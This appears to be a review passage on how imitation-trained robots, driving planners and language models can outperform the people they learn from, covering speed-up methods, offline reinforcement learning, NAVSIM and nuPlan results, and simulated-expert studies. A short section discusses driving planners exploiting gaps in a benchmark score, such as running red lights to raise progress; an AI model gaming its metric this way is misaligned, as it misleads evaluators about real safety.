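Arachchige and colleagues tested this on five simulated tasks. The speed-ups below compare only successful runs with the recorded demonstrations. The plain fast clone is the same kind of policy, run at a higher fixed rate without these changes.

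| Task | Normal clone: success | Plain fast clone: success | Speed-up | SAIL: success | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a block | 100% | 95% | 1.6× | 100% | 4.0× |
| Move a can | 97% | 87% | 2.5× | 92% | 3.2× |
| Place a square nut | 83% | 55% | 2.2× | 86% | 1.2× |
| Stack blocks | 100% | 98% | 2.3× | 98% | 3.5× |
| Put away a mug | 68% | 56% | 1.7× | 72% | 2.1× |

SAIL kept nearly all of the normal clone's reliability, but it gained little speed on the square nut, which requires precision. On real robots, SAIL attempted seven tasks, such as stacking cups and folding cloth, ten times each. Its successful runs were 1.8 to 3.3 times as fast as the demonstrations. It succeeded in 48 of the 70 attempts, compared with 34 for the plain fast clone. However, SAIL succeeded only four times with the cups and three times with the cloth. These tests did not include a clone at normal speed,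 so we can't tell how much the extra speed reduced reliability.

DemoSpeedup changes the recordings instead. *AdaTempo* (2026), which describes a related method, treats this as one of two main approaches, the other being to change the speed while the robot is running. DemoSpeedup relies on the idea that operators vary more where precision matters less. People carry a pen through the air along many different paths, but they all lower it into a cup in much the same way. The method has four steps:

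1. Train an ordinary clone on the recordings.
2. At each recorded moment, sample many actions from this clone and measure how much they vary.
3. Mark the stretches with little variation as precise and the rest as casual.
4. Speed up the casual stretches more than the precise ones, and train a new clone on the result.

Guo, Xue and colleagues tried this with two common kinds of policy on 11 simulated tasks. With one of them, called ACT, the new clones finished 2.1 times as fast as clones trained at the original speed. Their success rates averaged 74% across the tasks, compared with 70% for the original clones and 62% for the original clones with their commands thinned out to double the speed. (The paper prints 82%, 77% and 69%, which are the totals for 11 tasks divided by ten.)

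On a real two-armed robot, the new clones were 1.6 to 2.8 times as fast on five tasks, and their overall success rate was slightly higher with both kinds of policy. One task was to pick up bags from a moving conveyor belt and scan them. When the researchers doubled the belt's speed, the original clones handled 2 and 7 bags out of 30 with the two kinds of policy, while the new ones handled 16 and 27.

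A faster clone could also be more reliable. Guo, Xue and colleagues suggest that it makes fewer decisions per task, which leaves fewer chances for errors to compound. Slow recordings may also be hard to learn from, since little changes from one step to the next.

Neither method uses a reward, but both rely on more than the demonstrations. SAIL adds a better motor controller and rules for when to slow down. DemoSpeedup adds a hand-chosen speed-up factor and the assumption that variation marks the easy parts. SAIL's speed-ups are relative to the recorded demonstrations, while DemoSpeedup's are relative to a normal-speed clone. Neither method is compared with an operator asked to hurry.

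### Deciding where to go faster

Li and colleagues dispute the assumption behind DemoSpeedup. In their simulations, actions varied most while the arm was carrying something quickly, which was also when the operators had the least room to speed up. Merging commands there lowered the success rate by 34 percentage points. They tested a simplified version on different tasks, so this doesn't contradict DemoSpeedup's results, but it does show that freedom to choose a path doesn't always mean room to move faster.

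The alternative rule merges consecutive commands only while their sum stays within what the arm can do in one step. With a limit of 5 cm, movements of 1, 2, 4 and 4 cm become 3, 4 and 4 cm. The arm therefore speeds up only where the operator moved it more slowly than it could go. When at most two commands were merged at a time, the can task went from 92% success in 110 steps to 96% in 92. Placing the square nut went from 62% in 168 steps to 76% in 115, and hanging a tool on a frame went from 16% in 536 steps to 24% in 339. A clone that doubled the speed uniformly never hung the tool.

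These speed gains are smaller than those of SAIL or DemoSpeedup, and all of these experiments were in simulation. The gains also depend on the demonstrator being slow. When the recordings came from a program that already used 95% of the permitted movement, the rule merged almost nothing and the clone stayed at its normal pace.

Other methods set the pace in different ways. VOLT labels each stretch of a recording to be sped up or left alone, while *RePace* (Lee, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to choose a speed profile for the whole recording. On three tasks with a real arm, RePace matched or beat the success rates of the other acceleration methods and finished successful attempts sooner. *AutoSpeed* (2026) describes a policy that learns its speed during training without labels, and *EgoSpeedUp* (2026) takes the target pace from videos of people.

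Moon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior*, learn the pace from people who move faster. They mainly use recordings in which a person holds the gripper and moves it directly instead of steering a robot arm. A model learns to predict these people's speed from the shape of the path, camera images and the task instruction. The researchers then retime slower recordings to the predicted pace and train a policy on the result. A new motor controller follows this pace and slows down only where the robot reaches a physical limit.

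On a real robot, the method learned the movement from all the handheld recordings and took the pace from the shortest quarter of them. The resulting policy stacked three cups in 3.50 seconds, compared with 6.02 seconds for a policy trained at the original pace, and both succeeded in 29 of 30 attempts. A policy trained only on the shortest quarter succeeded in 9 of 30, because discarding the slower recordings also discards information about the movement.

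SAIL, trained on teleoperated recordings, took 14.71 seconds to stack the same pyramid. Even Moon and colleagues' slower policy took less than half that time. The comparison is rough because the robots and software differ, but it suggests that much of the slowness came from steering an arm remotely. Beating a teleoperated recording is therefore easier than beating the same person using a handheld gripper, let alone bare hands.

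### Joining the good halves

All of these methods keep the demonstrator's route and change its timing. A reward can also change the route. Suppose two people use a robot arm to put a cup on a shelf, and both pass through the same midpoint, with the cup held just above the table. The first reaches the midpoint in 4 seconds but then fumbles and needs another 20. The second takes 15 seconds to reach it and 5 to finish. Their totals are 24 and 20 seconds, an average of 22.

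A clone that responds only to the present situation copies each of the two openings half the time and, once at the midpoint, each of the two endings half the time. Its four possible runs are equally likely and take 9, 20, 24 and 35 seconds, so it also averages 22 seconds. Always choosing the most common action doesn't help, because each opening and each ending appears once in the demonstrations.

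Reinforcement learning from fixed data, usually called offline reinforcement learning, can do better. Give every second a reward of −1, and write Q(s, a) for the best total reward still available after taking action a in situation s. If the action earns r and leads to situation s′, then

Q(s, a) = r + max over a′ of Q(s′, a′).

At the midpoint, the first person's ending is worth −20 and the second's is worth −5, so the best value there is −5. At the start, the first person's opening is therefore worth −4 − 5 = −9, and the second's is worth −15 − 5 = −20. The learner combines the first person's opening with the second person's ending, which researchers call stitching, and finishes in 9 seconds, although nobody demonstrated that run.

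The demonstrators need not have been trying to save time. An engineer can score old recordings by a new standard, such as how much the cup tilts, and run the same calculation, if the recordings capture what the standard measures. But the two runs must match where they are joined. If the first person reaches the midpoint with the cup at an angle, the second person's ending may not work from there.

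Taking the maximum is also risky. If an action appears only once in the data and happened to go well, its estimated value may be much too high, and the learner can't try it again to check. Many methods therefore subtract a penalty from the value of actions that appear rarely in the data.

### When reward-based learning beats cloning

Some early experiments found that offline reinforcement learning greatly outperformed cloning, and others found the reverse. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) tried to explain the difference in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* They mostly considered tasks where a whole run earns at most one point, such as grasping an object, which either succeeds or fails.

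If the recordings come from a perfect expert and we assume nothing else about the task, a reward brings no advantage. In the worst case, any method falls short of the expert by an amount that grows with S × H / N, where S is the number of possible situations, H the length of the task and N the number of recorded steps. Cloning already comes close to this limit. The shortfall comes from situations missing from the recordings, where a reward-based learner has no data either.

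Kumar and colleagues identify conditions under which the reward does help:

- **Few critical moments.** A robot crossing a wide room can take many routes, but at a narrow doorway only a few actions will do. The reward can help it learn that many actions are good enough in the open room, whereas a clone tries to reproduce the expert's exact choices.
- **Different starting positions.** If the robot starts from other places than the expert did, it needs some situations more often than the recordings show them.
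- **Noisy recordings.** Mistakes can show the learner what to avoid and how to recover. If the noisy data also cover what the best policy would do, the guaranteed limit on the shortfall grows with √H, compared with H for a clone of the expert. Making a task four times as long then doubles the first limit and quadruples the second.

The experiments included three simulated robot-arm tasks with several stages. The expert was a hand-written program, and a noisy version of it supplied failed attempts. All data sets for a given task were the same size. The reward-based learner was conservative Q-learning, which uses deliberately low estimates of value.

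| Task | Cloning, expert data | Reward, expert data | Reward, expert data, tuned | Reward, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place, open, grasp | 14.5% | 12.3% | 23.5% | 85.7% |
| Close, open, grasp | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Open, grasp | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% | 92.4% |

The noisy data mattered much more than the reward alone. Without careful tuning, the reward-based learner did worse than the clone on two of the three tasks. When the demonstrations came from human experts, the advantage mostly disappeared. On four tasks with a simulated robot hand, the tuned learner did better than the clone at hammering (78% to 71%) and handling a pen (74% to 73%) but worse at opening a door (79% to 86%). Both scored zero at moving an object.

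This study compares the learner with a clone of the demonstrator, not with the demonstrator. A clone that succeeds 14.5% of the time has probably made many errors in copying its expert, so a learner that beats it may only be correcting those errors. The stitching example shows that offline reinforcement learning can beat everyone who supplied the data, but these results don't establish how often it does.

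### Practising on the robot

Fixed recordings can't reveal how well an action works if nobody has tried it. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, therefore let robots practise. Their model, from the company Physical Intelligence, is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. It begins with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and then learns from its own attempts, by a method called RECAP:

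1. Let the robot attempt the task. A person marks each attempt as a success or failure, and an expert sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.
2. Train a second network, the value function, to predict from the images how many steps remain until success. Failures count as very long runs.
3. Use these predictions to estimate each action's advantage, meaning how much better it turned out than expected.
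4. Train the model on all the data, with an extra input that marks each action as having a positive or negative advantage. In use, ask the model for positive actions.

Suppose the value function predicts 60 remaining steps and, ten steps later, predicts 40. The robot has made 20 steps' worth of progress in ten, so the advantage is +10. If the second prediction is 55, the advantage is −5. In practice, the threshold between positive and negative varies by task. The final stage of training is still imitation, but the model now imitates both people and earlier versions of itself, and it can distinguish better actions from worse ones.

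The value function adds time as a standard, which human corrections don't do reliably. Amin and colleagues note that experts who take over can fix large mistakes but can't be expected to improve subtle things such as overall speed. They still automatically marked the corrections as positive.

The tests had the model fold laundry, make espresso and assemble cardboard boxes, and measured throughput, the number of successes per hour. The fairest comparison is with the same model after it had imitated demonstrations of the task but before it practised, though even that version was not trained by imitation alone, because its earlier training had used advantage labels. Practice more than doubled throughput for espresso and the harder laundry task, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates exceeded 90% on everything except the harder laundry task. The final model also clearly beat an older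 one trained purely by imitation.

Two rounds of practice on T-shirts and shorts, with 300 attempts in each and no human corrections, raised throughput by 50%. For boxes, each round had 600 unaided attempts and 360 with human corrections. Throughput fell after the first round, then reached twice its original level after the second. Another test set a stricter standard, requiring a folded T-shirt's collar to face up. The shirt was laid out in a way that often made the earlier model fail. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the new model succeeded 97% of the time.

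These comparisons are all between models, so they don't show whether the robot outperformed its operators. A later system from the same company provides that comparison. In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) left the large model unchanged and trained a small network to edit the movements it proposes during the most delicate part of a task. The small network receives those proposed movements and a compressed summary of what the large model has computed. Training rewards success and penalises straying far from the proposal. A discount factor makes an early success count for more than a late one, so training favours finishing quickly.

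The four tasks were driving a tiny screw, fastening a zip tie and plugging in an Ethernet cable and a charger. The delicate part of each task became up to three times as fast, and success with the screw rose from 20% to 65%. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) reports that the median attempt with the Ethernet cable took 228 steps for the large model, 146 for people operating the arm and 66 for the trained network, or about 4.6, 2.9 and 1.3 seconds at 50 steps per second. Half of the network's attempts were faster than any of the recorded demonstrations. The training used 15 minutes of robot data and took two hours in all.

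After imitation alone, the robot was slower than its teachers. Practice with a reward then made it more than twice as fast as they were. This is good evidence that the robot beat the recorded demonstrations, including the fastest, but weaker evidence that it would beat the people themselves, because they weren't racing when they made the recordings and had to work through teleoperation equipment.

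A factory would also care how often the robot fails. *KinetIQ Ascend*, a report by the robot company Humanoid, sets a target of 99.9% success at human speed or faster. At that rate, a robot that repeats a task 1,000 times a day would fail about once a day, compared with about 100 times at a 90% success rate.

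## Driving models judged by safety and progress

A robot arm that works faster without failing more often has usually improved, but a car that gets further in four seconds may only have driven more dangerously. Benchmarks for driving models therefore combine progress with safety, and a model trained to imitate people can rank near the top or near the bottom depending on what the benchmark measures.

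### Resembling the driver and driving well

Driving researchers call the controller a planner because it outputs a path for the next few seconds. Open-loop scoring compares this path with the one a human driver took from the same position. The car never follows the planned path, so this method can't measure where it would have led. In closed-loop scoring, the planner drives in a simulator, where each decision affects the next situation, and is scored on what happens.

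*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared open-loop and closed-loop scores on nuPlan, a collection of 1,300 hours of real driving with its own simulator. The open-loop score measures how far the planned positions and headings are from the human's over eight seconds, and a large enough error gives a score of zero. For the closed-loop score, the planner drives in the simulator for 15 seconds and earns points for making progress, keeping safe distances, obeying the speed limit and driving comfortably. It loses most or all of these points if it causes a collision, leaves the road, drives the wrong way or makes no progress. The surrounding traffic either replays its recorded movements or reacts to the planner's car by simple rules.

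| Planner | Type | Open-loop | Closed-loop, replayed traffic | Closed-loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules, with learned corrections | 84 | 93 | 92 |
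| Recorded human path | Replay | 100 | 94 | 80 |

Leaving out the hybrid and the replay, the closed-loop ranking is almost the open-loop ranking upside down. IDM, the Intelligent Driver Model, is more than 20 years old and learns nothing. It follows the centre of the lane and sets the car's acceleration to

a × (1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²),

where a is the largest acceleration allowed, v is the speed, v₀ is the target speed, s is the distance to the car ahead and s* is the gap to keep. The exponent δ sets how the acceleration tapers off as the car approaches v₀. On an empty road the car speeds up until it reaches v₀. If the gap shrinks to s*, the last term equals 1 and a moving car slows down. This formula drove better than every learned planner in the comparison.

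*Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the nuPlan benchmark paper, reports the same split between learned and rule-based planners. It warns that the reactive traffic follows a formula similar to IDM's, which may give IDM an unfair advantage. But IDM also outscores the learned planners, by a smaller margin, when the traffic replays recorded movements.

Dauner and colleagues built PDM-Closed on IDM. It runs IDM's formula at five target speeds, in the middle of the lane and a metre to either side. It simulates the 15 resulting paths for four seconds and picks the best by a score that closely resembles the benchmark's own. Its closed-loop score is therefore high partly because it chooses paths by nearly the same standard that is used to judge it.

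PDM-Open, a small network, had the best open-loop score, meaning that it predicted the human path more accurately than any other planner. Its only inputs were the car's own recent motion and the centre line of its route, so it had no information about other cars. In the simulator its errors accumulated until the car left the road, a case of distribution shift. IDM drove better in the simulator but predicted the human path less accurately. In one scenario it drove safely in a different lane from the human, which the open-loop score counts as a large error. Cutting IDM's maximum acceleration to a tenth of its original value brought its path closer to the human's, raising its open-loop score from 38 to 48, but lowered its score in reactive traffic from 77 to 54.

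PDM-Hybrid shows the mismatch most clearly. The simulator uses only the first two seconds of a plan to control the car. PDM-Hybrid keeps those two seconds from PDM-Closed and adds learned corrections to the rest, which doubles the open-loop score from 42 to 84 without changing how the car drives. When Dauner and colleagues applied the corrections to the whole plan, the open-loop score rose to 87, but the score in reactive traffic fell from 92 to 58.

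They describe the two kinds of score as negatively correlated. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) later compared 83 planners in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* and found almost no correlation, so closeness to the human path is probably uninformative rather than a sign of bad driving.

The recorded human path scores 94 with replayed traffic, losing points partly because the simulated car does not follow it exactly. It scores only 80 in reactive traffic, because the other cars behave differently than they did in the recording and the recorded path can't adjust to them. PDM-Closed scores 12 points higher than the recording in reactive traffic, but a person driving in the simulator would have adapted too.

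### Waymo's penalties for collisions

A year earlier, researchers at Waymo, the robotaxi company, had added a measure of safety to the training itself. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into 10-second segments, of which 6.4 million were for training. Their planner maximises

expected total reward + λ × average log-probability of the recorded actions,

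where λ sets the weight of imitation. The reward is a penalty for coming within a metre of another vehicle or of the road's edge. In ordinary traffic the recordings are plentiful and guide the planner, while in rare situations it depends mostly on the penalty.

The table gives results for planners trained on the hardest tenth of the segments. A failure is a segment with at least one collision or departure from the road.

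| Training | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all segments | Distance covered, relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation in the simulator | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation plus reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, the combination failed 38% less often than the better imitator. Over all segments, it did no better than that imitator and covered less ground. Which planner ranks higher therefore depends on whether the standard counts safety in difficult traffic or progress. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without much loss of safety. These comparisons between planners don't show how either would rank against the drivers.

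The researchers also examined 40 failures of each of these two planners. Seven of the combination's failures came from moving into another lane at the wrong time or place, and none of the imitator's did. The reward included nothing about lanes, and these seven failures seem to result from that omission. In another 15 of the combination's failures, compared with six of the imitator's, a replayed car hit the planner's car because the planner's car was no longer where the human's had been. Replayed traffic therefore penalises departures from the human's driving, even sensible ones.

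### How NAVSIM scores a path

In 2024 Dauner, Hallgarten and a larger group introduced a benchmark that scores driving without running a full simulation, in *NAVSIM* (2024). The model sees real camera images and commits to a path for the next four seconds. A simple simulation then moves the car along that path while the other traffic replays its recorded movements. The score has five components, each between 0 and 1:

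- **Collisions (NC).** A collision that is the car's fault gives 0 if it is with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, and 0.5 if it is with a fixed object.
- **Staying on the road (DAC).** Leaving the drivable area gives 0.
- **Progress (EP).** This is the distance covered along the route, divided by an estimate of the most that was safely possible. PDM-Closed supplies the estimate.
- **Time to collision (TTC).** The car gets 0 if at any moment it would soon hit something by continuing at the same speed in the same direction.
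- **Comfort (C).** The car's acceleration, and the rate at which it changes, must stay within set limits.

They combine as

score = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12.

A faultless path that covers 70% of the possible distance receives a score of (3.5 + 5 + 2)/12, or 87.5%. A path that covers the whole distance but comes too close to another car receives 7/12, or 58%. A path that leaves the road receives zero, regardless of how far it goes.

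The recorded human drivers average 94.8 out of 100. They score 100 for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, 99.9 for comfort and 87.5 for progress. Nearly all of the missing 5.2 points come from progress, which has a weight of 5/12 in the score (12.5 × 5/12 ≈ 5.2).

The human's perfect safety record is largely due to how the designers chose the scenes. They removed scenes where a car could score above 80% by holding its speed and direction, because these were too easy. They also removed scenes where the human scored below 80%, to ensure that an acceptable solution existed and to eliminate labelling errors. Before filtering, the human average was 91. Any collision, departure from the road or failure on time to collision puts a path below 80%, so the filter should remove every scene where the human had one. A model can therefore beat the human baseline only on progress,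 apart from a negligible margin on comfort, and all the scenes where it drives badly count towards its score.

The drivers were also not trying to maximise progress. *NAVSIM* points out that imitation alone cannot earn a full progress score, because progress is measured against a rule-based planner with exact knowledge of the scene.

### From copying drivers to outscoring them

An exact copy of the human drivers would score 94.8 on these scenes. The four imitation-trained models that the NAVSIM team tested with camera images scored between 83.4 and 84.0. One of the best, TransFuser, left the road in about 7% of scenes and scored 79.2 for progress, compared with 87.5 for the human drivers. DiffusionDrive, a later imitation-trained model, scored 88.1 overall.

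Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hydra-MDP*, won the first NAVSIM competition by training on the score's components as well as on the human paths. Their method works as follows:

1. Group 700,000 recorded paths into 8,192 typical ones.
2. Simulate every typical path in every training scene and record its score on each component.
3. Train a network to predict these scores from the sensors, along with how close each path is to the human's.
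4. In use, choose the path with the best weighted combination of predictions.

The best combinations weighted closeness to the human path at 0.01 to 0.1, collisions and staying on the road at 0.1 to 1 each, and the other components together at 1 to 10. With the same vision network and typical paths, imitation alone scored 80.9 and the full method scored 86.5. Most of the improvement came from staying on the road, where the score rose from 89.1 to 96.0. Larger vision networks raised the full method's score to 91.0. Training on the overall score instead of its components did not help, so the breakdown of the score was useful information.

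Later models came closer to the human figure in the same general way. *Driving on Registers* (2026) presents DrivoR, which reached 93.7 in January, and *CLOVER* (2026) reports 94.5 in May. In September, a team at the carmaker Xiaomi reported 95.3 in *DriveZero* (2026), and believes this is the first time a model driving from sensor data has passed the human figure. In November, *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presented DriveSTA, which reached 95.1 with the benchmark's own training scenes and 95.6 with additional simulated ones.

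| Driver | Collisions | On the road | Time to collision | Progress | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded humans | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87.5 | 94.8 |
| TransFuser | 97.7 | 92.8 | 92.8 | 79.2 | 84.0 |
| Hydra-MDP | 98.7 | 98.2 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 91.0 |
| DrivoR | 99.0 | 98.9 | 96.7 | 90.0 | 93.7 |
| CLOVER | 99.1 | 99.0 | 96.9 | 91.7 | 94.5 |
| DriveZero, extra simulated scenes | 99.2 | 99.4 | 97.3 | 92.5 | 95.3 |
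| DriveSTA, benchmark scenes only | 99.2 | 99.2 | 96.8 | 92.9 | 95.1 |

DriveZero leads the human driver by five points on progress, which adds 5 × 5/12, or about 2.1 points, to its total. Its failures on the safety components subtract about 1.6 points, so it wins by half a point. It scored 99.4 for staying on the road, which means it left the road in roughly 70 of the test set's 12,000 or so scenes. Most passengers would probably prefer the human driver, who never left the road.

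DriveZero imitates a program called DriveRL, which the Xiaomi team first trained by reinforcement learning in simulated worlds built from recorded scenes. DriveRL started from random behaviour and had access to the exact positions of everything around it. DriveZero then learned from camera images to reproduce DriveRL's paths and to predict the components of the score for each path it proposed. DriveZero scored higher than the human drivers but not higher than DriveRL, which scores 95.8.

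On nuPlan, DriveRL also outscored the replayed human path in all three sets of scenarios, by 0.5 to 4 points with replayed traffic and by 14 to 20 points with reactive traffic. The margins with replayed traffic are fairer, because the recorded human path can't adjust when other vehicles behave differently than they did in the original drive.

Rao and colleagues stay closer to the human drivers, using their recorded paths as sensible starting points and simulated scores to guide improvement. They bend each path smoothly towards different end points and simulate the results. Paths that score at least 95% and pass further checks become additional examples to imitate, giving 2.61 million for about 96,000 scenes. They also train a second network on both good and bad paths to predict the score. The planner proposes 64 paths, refines them and chooses the one with the highest predicted score.

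An experiment by the Xiaomi team suggests that the choice of demonstrator matters less than training the model to predict the score. They trained three versions of a smaller DriveZero, all with the part that predicts the score's components. The version trained on human paths scored 93.9, and the one trained on DriveRL's paths scored 93.6. The third, for which DriveRL also supplied paths towards destinations the human had not been heading for, scored 94.4. All three scored far above the models trained only to imitate, although differences in design make that comparison rough.

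*Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (2026) examines scenes where the human driver scored below 85 and so had the most room to improve. Its method, which runs imitation and reinforcement learning in parallel, raised the average score in these scenes from 82.3 to 83.9, mainly by increasing progress and comfort.

### Good drivers who break the rules

A model trained on a score may learn to exploit what the score omits. NAVSIM's designers acknowledge that its first version ignores traffic lights and stop signs, and doesn't penalize a car for being hit from behind. A planner could therefore raise its progress score by running a red light, as long as it hit nobody. Running red lights probably explains little of DriveZero's lead, since DriveZero obeyed traffic lights in 99.3% of the real scenes in a later, harder test.

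A less obvious problem is that the score relies on hindsight, because it tests a path only against what the traffic actually did. The Xiaomi team shows scenes where the human hesitates or stays stopped on a clear road while DriveZero drives on. Some of these drivers may have been too timid, and others may have slowed down for a pedestrian who looked about to step out and then didn't, but the score treats both the same way.

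People also break rules for good reasons, such as crossing into the opposite lane to get around an obstacle. Cao and colleagues, who include several of the original designers, allowed for this in NAVSIM's second version. It adds traffic lights, driving direction, lane keeping and a stricter comfort test to the score, but ignores a violation if the human driver committed the same one in that scene. A planner that crosses the line to pass an obstacle avoids the penalty if the human crossed it too, but presumably not if the human waited. Cao and colleagues admit that the exemption could hide real failures, because human driving "is not always a gold standard for safety".

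It is unclear whether any model has beaten the human drivers on the extended score. *SimWAM* (2026) lists the humans at 90.3 on the original test scenes, and *CLOVER* reports 90.4 for its model. But the model scored only 87.2 with the benchmark's original code, before the designers corrected the exemption for human violations. The humans' 90.3 may come from that original code, because the component scores *SimWAM* lists for them would give about 94 under the published formula. Cao and colleagues also discourage using the extended score on these scenes without the rest of their new test.

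That test has a second stage. After the model plans its first four seconds, it receives artificial images from positions where the car might have ended up, and has to plan again. Results from positions nearest the end of its first path count most. Cao and colleagues tried this on a camera-only version of TransFuser trained by imitation. It scored 62.3 on the real images and 61.0 on artificial images of the same scenes, but 44.2 from the displaced positions. Switching to artificial images lowered the score by only 1.3 points, so most of the drop came from starting somewhere the human had not been.

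DriveZero has the highest published score on this test, 57.1, just ahead of PDM-Closed at 56.6. The test has no human score for comparison, and one could not be calculated from recordings for the second stage because nobody drove from those positions.

According to *SimWAM*, Waymo's benchmark compares a planned path with three alternatives that people have rated from 0 to 10. A planner can score well by choosing any highly rated path, even if the recorded driver didn't take it.

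The Xiaomi team also tested DriveZero in HUGSIM, a simulator built from real recordings in which the model drives continuously and its earlier decisions affect the situations it faces later. The version that beat the human score on NAVSIM, with no training in HUGSIM, covered an average of 87.5% of the route in easy scenarios, 34.6% in hard ones and 54.5% overall.

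## Language models trained on human text

Drivers and the designers of driving benchmarks want roughly the same thing, which is for the car to reach its destination without a collision. Language models learn from text that people wrote to inform, sell, joke, complain or win arguments. Hardly any of those writers were trying to meet the standards that people now apply to the models, which are mostly truth and usefulness.

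In the first stage of its training, a language model is a behavioural clone of the millions of people who wrote its training text. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training raises the probability of the token the writer chose, whether or not the sentence is true. If 30% of the texts that mention a battle give the wrong year, a model that copies them exactly also gives the wrong year 30% of the time.

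Developers then usually train the model on answers written by paid workers. Cunningham counts this as imitation too, but of a much smaller group who are mostly not experts, and suspects that the model loses some specialist knowledge as a result. Next comes reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that raters prefer or that pass a program's checks. All of today's strongest models have had such training, so nobody can credit their achievements to imitation alone. Most of the evidence about imitation on its own comes from theory, simulations and older or smaller models.

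### Five ways to give better answers than the writers

Cunningham lists five ways a model that only imitates people could answer questions better than they do. One is to remove the noise in people's answers by always giving their typical answer, as the equations fitted to the judgments of Goldberg's psychologists did. Such a model can beat the average person and sometimes the best one, but it can only tie with the average of everybody's answers, because it gives that average.

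A model that copies specialists in different fields can outscore each of them, as in the exam where the copy beat both the lawyer and the cryptographer, though not the better of the two on each question. A model that predicts the likely answer to each question will sound like a hydrologist on water and an entomologist on insects, but also like an astrologer on astrology. When asked about the characteristics of Virgos in October 2023, GPT-4 listed them matter-of-factly.

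Cunningham's other three mechanisms could in principle beat even the best person on each question. One is interpolation, in which a model combines what different people know. Suppose a field yields 10 tonnes with both irrigation and fertiliser. One farmer has seen the yield fall to 8 tonnes without irrigation, and another has seen it fall to 7 without fertiliser. If the two effects add up, the yield without either is 5 tonnes. Neither farmer has enough information to work this out, but a model trained on both farmers' records does.

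Real examples of interpolation are less clear. Catalan made up only about 0.02% of GPT-3's training text, yet the model answered questions in Catalan fairly well. Cunningham infers that it could answer some questions that no Catalan speaker could. Somebody presumably knew those answers in another language, so the model would have outperformed Catalan speakers but not everybody. Cunningham had not found a question that a language model could answer accurately and no person could.

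The fourth mechanism is better priors, meaning better assumptions about which patterns are likely. Centuries of astronomical records might contain a cycle that no astronomer has noticed. If a model trained on those records is asked where Venus will be on 16 June, it may give the astronomers' answer, because it is predicting what an astronomer would reply. If it is given an unfinished observation log to complete, such as "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", it may give the true position, because it is now predicting the record. This example is hypothetical, and Cunningham knew of no clear real one.

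The last mechanism uses tacit knowledge, which people apply without being able to explain it. Many people can recognise a persuasive speech or an attractive picture but can't produce one. A model that has learned to predict their judgements can search for the speech or picture they would rate highest. This kind of method produced the summaries that raters preferred to human-written ones. It differs from behavioural cloning because it imitates people's judgements rather than their writing and adds a search for a high score.

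In Cunningham's mathematical model, a copy can also do worse than the people it imitates. If one person writes down only part of what they know, the copy does worse than that person on the rest. If two people write about everything, including subjects they are guessing about, the copy averages their beliefs and does worse than each person on the questions that person knows the answer to.

Many tests can't detect a model that is better than people, because they treat human answers as correct. This is unavoidable for some tasks, since a sentence means roughly what readers take it to mean. For other tasks, researchers can establish the right answer another way. For example, a researcher could photograph real dogs and blur the pictures until people can't tell what they show. A classifier trained only on human labels might still recognise the dogs, and the researcher would know that it was right.

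### Which differences between experts help

Abreu and colleagues tested versions of the first three mechanisms on simulated experts, whose knowledge they could control exactly. They took a realistically structured network of facts and replaced the names with invented ones, so that no model could already know the answers. Each expert believed some of these facts and some falsehoods, and wrote paragraphs listing those beliefs. The researchers trained a language model on all the experts' paragraphs, then tested it by having it complete sentences about the facts.

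In the simulation that tested skill denoising, the experts made independent mistakes, and a model's most probable answers were far more accurate than the experts' own. When the model instead sampled at a temperature of one, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%.

Skill selection requires experts who have different specialities and write mostly about those. The researchers divided the facts into 5,000 topics. An expert who was right about a share s of a topic wrote each fact in it with probability

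p = αs + (1 − α).

The parameter α sets how strongly experts avoid writing about topics they don't know. At α = 1, they never write about topics they know nothing about, and at α = 0.8, they write about such topics a fifth as often as topics they know perfectly. Even when each expert knew only 1% of all the facts, the model became almost perfectly accurate with enough experts. Its accuracy rose as α increased from 0.8 to 1.

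To see why writing habits matter, suppose one expert in 100 knows a topic perfectly and the other 99 know nothing about it. At α = 0.9, each of the 99 answers a given question about the topic a tenth as often as the one who knows it. The right answer then makes up 1/(1 + 9.9), or about 9%, of the answers in the training data. If the wrong answers are all different, the right one is still the most common, so a model that gives its most probable answer will be correct. But if 11 of the 99 share a misconception, their answer is more common than the right one.

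The simulated experts did not share misconceptions, because the researchers created each expert's false facts through random substitutions. Voting may therefore explain part of the model's success in this test.

Skill generalisation means answering questions that no single expert could. For example, one expert might know which country a singer comes from, and another might know that country's capital. The test asks for the capital of the singer's country. To test this, Abreu and colleagues used a larger model, with a billion parameters, and trained it on the single facts and on examples of two-step facts that fell within one expert's topic.

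The model's accuracy on two-step questions that crossed topics rose steadily with the number of examples. With all 80,000 examples, it reached 34%, compared with 20% for a baseline that used a simple shortcut. Stating the single facts in more varied wording raised accuracy to 37%, but varying the wording of the two-step examples made no difference. When the model could write out the intermediate step, its accuracy exceeded 60%.

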